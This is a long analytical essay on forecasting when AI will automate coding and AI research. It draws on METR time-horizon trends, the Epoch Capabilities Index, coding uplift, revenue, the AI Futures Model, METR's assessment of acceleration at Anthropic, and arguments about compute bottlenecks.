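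The time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, not how long the AI works. A model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

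### How fast horizons have grown

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170, and with 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The doubling time depends heavily on which models the fit includes:

| Models released | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
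|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 figure for version 1.1 reuses the old results for the earliest models. Horizons have clearly grown faster in recent years, but some of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks. On the new task set, the measured horizon was 57% shorter for one version of GPT-4 and 55% longer for GPT-5, which made the measured growth between them steeper.

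METR published another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which uses much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

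Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treated these times in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which is about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it could distort the doubling time itself. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

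METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, with a horizon of under four minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a horizon of an hour, so some of the rapid growth after 2024 came from easier gains. But the horizon still doubled every 3.7 months in the nine months from Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 320 minutes.

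### From a horizon to a date

Suppose a forecaster thinks that coding will be automated when AI can do a month of work, about 167 hours, with 80% reliability. Mythos Preview's horizon was 3.1 hours in April 2026, so the horizon must grow 54-fold, which takes log₂(54) = 5.75 doublings. AI would reach a one-month horizon in March 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in August 2029 if it doubles every seven.

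Another forecaster might require a work year of 2,000 hours, which is 9.33 doublings away.

| Doubling time | 167-hour work month | 2,000-hour work year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4 months | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 7 months | August 2029 | September 2031 |

The choice of threshold matters about as much as the trend, though people argue about the trend far more, perhaps because it is shown on a graph. Raising the threshold from a work month to a work year adds 14 months to the forecast if the doubling time is four months, and 25 if it is seven. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven adds 17 months to the forecast for a work month and 28 for a work year.

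No experiment can settle the threshold in advance. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier. By August, Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take months also require people to work together.

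Another approach is to estimate when AI will match people, who also fail more often at longer tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which the AI's success rate drops below theirs. This measure is very sensitive to the human results. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would fall from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as the people METR tested. The estimated date of matching people would change much less, from early 2026 to late 2026.

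For nearer thresholds, extrapolating the trend can give very different dates from expert forecasts. The median LEAP expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Extended from Mythos Preview's result, even the slower seven-month trend would reach eight hours by early 2027. Most panellists probably answered before METR published that result, when the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half, but extending the same trend from that horizon still gives September 2027. The experts must have either expected growth to slow a great deal or not extended the trend at all.

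### Exponential or faster

In the 2025 paper, METR compared several curves and found that an exponential curve matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing. But the comparison only included models up to March 2025, and horizons have since grown faster than that exponential curve predicted.

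There is a good argument that growth should eventually become faster than exponential. An AI that notices and fixes its own mistakes can keep going, so past some level of skill it could finish a task of any length. A finite amount of progress would then produce an infinite horizon, and each doubling would have to be easier than the last. AI that speeds up AI research could have a similar effect.

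A small change of this kind matters a lot. Say the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time. The time needed for n doublings is then

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

Starting from April 2026, the horizon reaches a work month in October 2027, five months earlier than with a constant doubling time. It reaches a work year in May 2028, a year earlier than with a constant doubling time. The infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in August 2029, when the seven-month trend reaches only a work month.

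The data so far are consistent with either a steady acceleration or a single change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on version 1.1, argues that horizons have grown about tenfold a year because developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget, so the essay predicts slower progress from 2026 or 2027.

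If growth were steadily accelerating, doubling times should keep shrinking. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt put them at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which looks like acceleration. But the doubling time in METR's latest update, 3.6 months (about 110 days), is longer than the 89 days it reported in January for models since 2024. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it doesn't support forecasts that rely on ever-shorter doubling times.

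### When the tests run out of hard tasks

The newest models matter most for the trend, but METR measures them least precisely. Only five of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take people 16 hours or more. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, METR has to extrapolate from the fitted curve to estimate where the model would begin to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Mythos Preview, it ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress at four months per doubling.

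METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the old tasks. It had released version 1.1 in January 2026, but the new version was already nearly saturated by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Writing longer tasks is slow, and timing them is expensive, since timing a month-long task even once means paying a professional for a month, and that person may fail. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that took at least eight hours.

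All benchmarks have this problem. Two very weak models both score about 0% and two very strong ones both score about 100%, however much they differ. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, get around it by joining many benchmarks into a single scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

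1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

and a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50% and one at 160 scores 73%, so the benchmark separates them well. Models at 190 and 200 score 98% and 99%, so it barely separates them. A harder benchmark can separate those two models, and models that have taken both tests link the two benchmarks to the same scale. Because no model has to take every test, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can appear on that scale without having any benchmark in common.

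In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the leading ECI score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. That 13-point rise in three months is nearly a year's growth at the August rate, though a single release can easily be above the trend. The pace may also have changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic's internal version of the ECI rose about twice as fast in the latest year as in the year before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

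A longer scale still does not give forecasters a threshold. A score of 200, for example, does not indicate whether a company could do without its programmers. A point also may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI has units that represent equal progress, so whether AI is "improving exponentially" depends on the measure. The same models have improved roughly exponentially in hours of human work and roughly linearly in ECI points. To get a date from the index, forecasters have to connect it to something with a more natural threshold.

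### Uplift

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume it grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo's central values in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, so the uplift goes from 2 to 3, then 5, 9 and 17. Reaching 20 takes log₂(19/1) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

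The threshold is less of a problem here than with time horizons. The group's full model implies an uplift of 32 in the median case, but using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. The Automated Coder is also defined by how much AI contributes to coding compared with people, which is nearly what uplift measures.

The uncertain number is today's uplift. METR ran a study that found between 1.04 and 1.2, and considered the result too low because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026 gave an average of 4. By November, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, staff there were informally reporting about 12, though for research in general and not only for coding. With everything else unchanged, the forecast becomes:

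| Uplift today | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 months |
| 2 | 21 months |
| 4 | 13 months |
| 12 | 4 months |

People may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. A constant bias would distort the estimated growth rate of uplift less than its estimated level, but the growth rate is uncertain too. In the Anthropic surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. Correcting for Mythos Preview being ahead of the company's usual trend gives a doubling time of three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

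### Revenue

Revenue is much easier to observe, and customers presumably pay for AI because it does something useful for them. Lifland and colleagues found that the annual revenue of the leading AI developer had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

revenue = revenue today × 10^(ECI points gained / 15).

If a forecaster guesses that the developer of the first Automated Coder will earn 30 times today's revenue, AI has to gain 15 × log₁₀(30), or about 22 points. At 15 points a year, that would take about a year and a half.

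Because the forecast links revenue to the ECI instead of directly to time, it can account for slower growth in capabilities, for example if data centre construction slows. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much of its computing power a company keeps for its own research. A company could build an Automated Coder and use it only internally. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but Lifland and colleagues expected this growth to slow soon and used a rate of five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold a year, revenue would take almost two years to reach 30 times today's level.

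The required revenue is also a guess, and probably a worse one than the required uplift. The group combines all three methods, giving uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from uplift, revenue and time horizons, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three. He tried not to look at the results while choosing, but the group acknowledges that its members may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

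### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. The people it times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new employee does in two hours than to what an expert does. Most jobs involve context, other people and results that are hard to score, and METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks.

Horizons are much longer on some kinds of work than on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't need new ideas. He had expected a factor of about four. In March 2026 he put the horizon on such tasks between a month and several years, though he thought the 90% horizon was far shorter.

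Greenblatt gave AI two software projects that he thought would take people three to 30 years. He guided it for an hour or two at the start and nudged it occasionally, and it completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. The AI can write its own tests, see what fails and try again, so a bad decision seldom ruins the project. On a task to improve an already well-optimised piece of AI research, it made only a few days to a bit over a week of progress. It was bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

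A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at four months per doubling. A forecast of when AI can copy an existing program should therefore be much earlier than METR's trend gives. Most AI research is unlike copying a program, because experiments are expensive and people disagree about what the results mean. For typical tasks inside AI companies, Greenblatt thought horizons were half or a third as long as METR's.

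Later evidence suggests a larger gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well its agents do on the company's own research. The agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*) and failed 75% of complex programming tasks in inference, the running of trained models. A 46% success rate puts the 50% horizon at roughly two to three hours, less than a tenth of the working week in METR's update.

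Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and finds an even larger difference. He uses company data to calculate horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam inferred these longer horizons from ECI scores; METR did not measure them directly.

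The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Suppose 15% of the requests inside a company are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the AI then has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On Mythos Preview's curve, that alone cuts the horizon from about three hours to 36 minutes. Impossible requests could therefore explain much of Naam's gap, but they would have much less effect on the 50% horizon, where OpenAI's agents also fall well short.

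METR's newest tasks test judgement more directly. Models designed evaluations for METR to use in its research, and staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. But there are too few such tasks to fit a trend.

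A high ECI score does not guarantee good work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have nearly equal ECI scores, but Fable scored 17 percentage points higher on these tasks.

A forecaster can allow for a constant gap between benchmarks and real work by adding a fixed number of doublings. A growing gap is harder to correct for, because it means real work follows a slower trend, and the error increases with every year of extrapolation. Greenblatt saw no rapid growth in the gap in March, but Naam finds that it widened between June and October. AI companies could settle whether the gap is growing by testing each new model on the same sample of their own past projects and publishing the results.

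## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that whatever caused past progress will keep working at the same pace. That may stop being true when AI does much of the research, because each better model then helps to build the next one. The trend would then bend upward, and a straight line through the old data would give dates that are too late.

In the compute method, training compute grows 0.56 orders of magnitude a year and algorithmic progress adds 0.48. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow 1.51 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1.03. A threshold six orders of magnitude away would then take four years to reach instead of 5.8. But the speed-up wouldn't stay at two, because it depends on how capable AI is, which in turn depends on how much AI has already sped up algorithmic progress.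 Forecasters therefore simulate the whole loop.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published one such simulation, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Its inputs are projections of how many people do research at the leading AI company and how much computing power the company uses for training, experiments and running AI workers. The modellers assume a split of computing power among these uses rather than searching for the best one.

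The simulation begins with coding. It splits coding into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute rises. Let Lᵢ be the labour that people and AI together put into task i, compared with what people used to put in alone. Total coding labour is

L = (average of Lᵢ^(−2))^(−1/2).

The exponent of −2 makes the slowest tasks count most. If AI made half the tasks 100 times faster and left the rest unchanged, L would rise only 1.4-fold. If the programmers who used to do the faster tasks also moved to the other half, L would rise 2.8-fold.

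Programmers who work side by side get in each other's way, so the model takes the square root of L as the speed of coding, s. Research also needs computing power for experiments. The rate at which the company gets through experiments, X, combines the two:

X = (α·c^ρ + (1 − α)·s^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here c is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, because compute has diminishing returns, and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The more negative ρ is, the more the scarcer input limits X. The group's central value is −0.155. With equal weights and fixed compute, coding ten times as fast multiplies X by 2.9, and coding 100 times as fast multiplies it by 6.7.

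In the December version, coding was fully automated once AI reached the time horizon that the forecaster required of an Automated Coder. The next step is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model multiplies X by taste to get total research effort. It bases the taste scale on human researchers. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and AI moves up this scale as effective compute grows. Taste becomes very valuable at this point because a company that chooses its experiments twice as well learns twice as much from the same computing power. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher.

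After that, people contribute little, and whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on two opposing effects. Better software makes AI better at research, but each doubling of software efficiency takes more research than the one before. Suppose every doubling needs twice as much research as the last. If AI also does research 2.5 times as fast after each doubling, each one takes 20% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates until it approaches some limit on how good software can be. If research gets only 1.6 times as fast, each doubling takes 25% longer and progress slows.

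Each simulated run uses its own randomly drawn parameter values and moves forward in small steps. At each step, it uses the current effective compute to calculate what AI can do, and from that the coding labour, experiments, taste and resulting improvement in software. The improvement, together with any growth in training compute, gives the effective compute for the next step. The computer records when the run passes each milestone.

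The group acknowledges that some of this is rough. The coding formula is a standard tool from economics. The modellers think it would be more accurate to describe how programmers delegate work to AI agents and review the results, but they didn't finish such a description in time.

Lifland and colleagues revised the model in August 2026. They added uplift and revenue as ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. They also changed the simulation so that better algorithms take effect only after a new AI system has been trained. In the earlier version, AI improved as soon as someone found a better algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs too likely.

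They also fixed a kind of double counting. The old version assumed that AI was not yet speeding up research, so it underestimated how much effective compute had produced the recent growth in time horizons, and therefore how much each doubling required. Adding AI's help to future years then made the dates too early. In the other direction, a new evaluation of research taste led Lifland to raise the rate at which AI's taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale.

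### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

An earlier, simpler model accompanied *AI 2027*. In mid-2025 titotal, a computational physicist, went through its code and published a long critique. The model's time-horizon method started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave about 40% weight each to a curve with a constant doubling time and a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

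titotal pointed out that the second curve reaches infinity after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, regardless of how short the horizon is at the start or how long it has to become. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035 for a superhuman coder, with the peak in 2026.

The accelerating curve also makes the required horizon matter much less. Lifland required a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic required a month and a half. Lifland's stricter requirement adds 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight months on the accelerating curve.

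The 10% was a guess, but the code treated both it and the starting horizon as certain. titotal also found the evidence for acceleration weak. For instance, the modellers had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. This would make the public trend steeper than the real one, because the older models were ready long before their release dates.

Lifland agreed to remove that argument and gave the 10% figure a range in a later version, but he kept the accelerating curve. An AI that can do any project a person can do, however long, has an infinite horizon, so the forecast uses a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. This is a fair answer to the complaint that infinity is absurd, but it does not justify the 10% figure or the assumption that the acceleration had already begun when AI could handle 15-minute tasks.

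The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. The AI Futures Project says this was largely because it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

The newer model was still very sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland's estimate of the horizon needed for an Automated Coder was by then about 130 years, or 16.4 doublings from Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026. The next table starts from a doubling time of four months and shows what happens if each doubling is a little easier or harder than the last.

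| Each doubling takes | One work year | 130 work years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | February 2030 | June 2034 |
| The same time | May 2029 | September 2031 |
| 5% less time | October 2028 | January 2030 |
| 10% less time | May 2028 | January 2029 |

For the longer requirement, assuming that each doubling is 5% easier than the last, rather than 5% harder, changes the forecast by more than four years. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right, because six doublings that each get 5% easier shorten the doubling time by only about a quarter, and published estimates of the doubling time differ by more than that. This is one reason the group now gives more weight to uplift.

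### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For a long time, modellers had to guess how much AI was speeding up research inside the leading companies. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff investigated this at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training compute, staffing, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but did not run its own tests on those models.

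Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main public evidence, which is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

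The true uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by a true ratio near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's progress had also been rather slow before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster by comparison.

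When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including them raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9 and rules out the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which progress returned to its old pace. The public models alone leave that possibility open.

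A company can speed up without help from AI. The acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models is one example, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor at Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration by October 2026.

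Outsiders cannot check that guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that access.

However, Anthropic's estimates were similar. In its public report in August, the company said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models of 15 July might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

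### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

The day after METR's report came out, Cotra argued that the finding was more dramatic than it sounded, because if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers about ten times as fast.

Training compute did not grow any faster, so better algorithms must account for all of the acceleration in effective compute. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

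Researchers find better algorithms by thinking and by running experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose that keeping up the old pace normally takes 50% more labour each year. A company that makes two years of progress in one then needs an extra 50% on top of that, which would raise the required speed-up from 6.5 to almost ten. Cotra's own figure for today is about ten, though she calls it very uncertain.

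She means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one day, which is much more useful than having ten times as many researchers. If coding speed rises with the square root of labour, as in the AI Futures Model, a company would need 100 times as many programmers to code ten times as fast.

Her estimate for algorithms is reasonable. At Epoch AI's growth rates, algorithms contribute 46% of the growth in effective compute, so they would have to improve 3.2 times as fast to double the total growth rate. But AI may have caused only part of the acceleration. The table shows how fast labour would have to be if AI caused 80% of it, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

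| Overall speed-up | Part due to AI | Algorithms | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 times as fast | 2.3 times as fast |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 4.5 | 20 |

The labour column depends on the square root in Cotra's formula, and there is little direct evidence for that square root. If labour has a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, researchers need to be only about four times as fast for algorithms to improve 2.6 times as fast. If its weight is one-third, they need to be 17 times as fast. The formula also doesn't include taste as a separate factor. If AI helps researchers choose better experiments, algorithms can improve faster without anyone working faster.

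Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But the figure comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

The amount of code that Anthropic's employees merge is a more objective measure. They merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Together, this evidence supports a severalfold speed-up more strongly than it supports a tenfold one specifically.

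Cotra's larger worry is that the speed-up compounds. If a tenfold gain in labour leads to better models sooner, and those models give a larger gain, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

### Keeping only the runs that match

METR's result surprised most modellers. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. (As a rough check, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of the simulated futures had reached 1.7 by November 2026.

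The group kept only the futures that matched, and in those the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. A simpler calculation, which extended the recent growth in research taste in a straight line, gave July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for uncertainty in the parameters.

The filtered model gives an earlier date partly because it starts from more capable AI. A run usually reaches a speed-up of 1.7 only if its AI has good research taste, and in the median surviving run, AI already matched a median human researcher in September 2026. The model also lets automation increase the pace further, while the straight line keeps the pace constant.

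The group then added a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This made the dates later, because most runs that reach 1.7 in November are below 1.2 in May and so accelerate faster.

This filter treats 1.7 as a fact, although METR's estimate is very uncertain. If METR's evidence were instead treated as five times as probable under a true speed-up of at least 1.7 as under a lower one, the fast 4% of runs would get about 17% of the weight. The slower runs, which the filter discards, would still determine most of the forecast. This example is crude, because a run with a speed-up of 1.6 fits METR's evidence nearly as well as one with 1.7.

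A surprise this large is also evidence that something is wrong with the model. The surviving runs have unusual parameter values, which are a poor guide to the next year if something the model leaves out caused the acceleration. The group looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusions. The February date is the earliest it found. Its other simple methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the forecasters drew on all of these methods for their own predictions.

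### The case for bottlenecks

Researchers who work faster still have to test their ideas. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) replied to Cotra that AI can write and debug an experiment in hours, but running it still takes cluster time, electricity and clean data. Suppose an experiment takes two days to code and eight to run. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 days to 8.2, and even instant coding would only reduce it to eight.

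Researchers could run more experiments at once. One researcher told METR that people used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement and now try far more of them. But running more experiments at once works only until the chips are fully used. AI workers need chips too, so a company that runs more AI workers has fewer chips left for experiments.

The effect of faster coding on X depends heavily on ρ. With equal weights, infinitely fast coding would raise X almost 90-fold if ρ is −0.155, the AI Futures Project's value, but only 1.4-fold if ρ is −2. Estimates of ρ from past data are a weak guide, because nobody has yet observed a company with a huge amount of research labour and few chips.

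The limit may also tighten over time. Some algorithms improve small models but not large ones, so researchers have to test important ideas at close to full scale. As the largest models grow, each of those tests uses more compute. A company could then have far more ideas than before but be able to test fewer of them properly.

Forethought points out that training could add a further delay of months for each new generation of AI, however quickly AI designed it. To allow for unknown delays of this kind, Halstead set a minimum of six months for the step from the Automated Coder to TED-AI in about a quarter of the simulated runs.

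Data may be the least studied limit. An implicit assumption of the AI Futures Model is that companies get better data as fast as they find better algorithms. AI can generate and check its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, but this is much harder for research whose results take months to check. Lifland thinks including data in the model would make its forecast dates somewhat later.

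Finally, a few tasks that AI can't do may limit how much it speeds up research. If people must still do a tenth of the work, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the other nine-tenths instantly. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

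Some of these points have good replies. Forethought notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed number of chips can do more each year. These gains help less with experiments that have to be as large as the newest models.

Another reply is that severe bottlenecks would imply a strange coincidence. With ρ = −2, making researchers ten times slower would make progress seven times slower, but making them ten times faster would make it only 1.4 times faster. Today's companies would have to be exactly at the point where extra labour stops helping. This may not be a coincidence, though, because a company that can spend money on either staff or chips will keep shifting it toward whichever is scarcer, which leads it to roughly that point.

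METR's results are evidence against the most severe bottlenecks. If ρ were −1, with equal weights and fixed experiment compute, faster labour could at most double the speed of algorithmic progress. The central estimate requires a factor of 2.6, so either labour and compute substitute for each other more easily than ρ = −1 implies, or something besides faster labour contributed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

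But a bottleneck that allows a 1.7-fold speed-up could still prevent a threefold one. For AI to triple the pace of progress while training compute grows as before, algorithms would have to improve 5.3 times as fast. Under Cotra's formula, researchers would then have to be 28 times as fast, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. With ρ = −0.155, they would have to be about 50 times as fast.

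*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by two METR researchers and seven economists, considers limits on data, experiments, training compute and inference compute. In a 2026 note for METR, the two researchers say that the evidence for any of these limits is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could narrow the range of possibilities considerably by publishing how much faster a research team makes progress when it gets more chips but no more staff, and the reverse.

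## Testing the methods against outcomes and combining them

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because people don't agree that it has arrived. Old predictions are little help, since Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 of them in which the experts' predictions looked much like both non-experts' predictions and predictions that had already failed.

Each year without AGI tests a forecaster's distribution slightly. Suppose one person gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gave it 5%. The first therefore gave a 70% chance that it wouldn't arrive by then, and the second gave 95%. If it doesn't, the result favours the second person by a factor of only 1.36 (95/70), so it could take many years to tell who was right. Forecasters therefore test themselves on questions that close sooner.

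### One year of forecasts

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of whom had heard about the survey through social media or the site's newsletter. The forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
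|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
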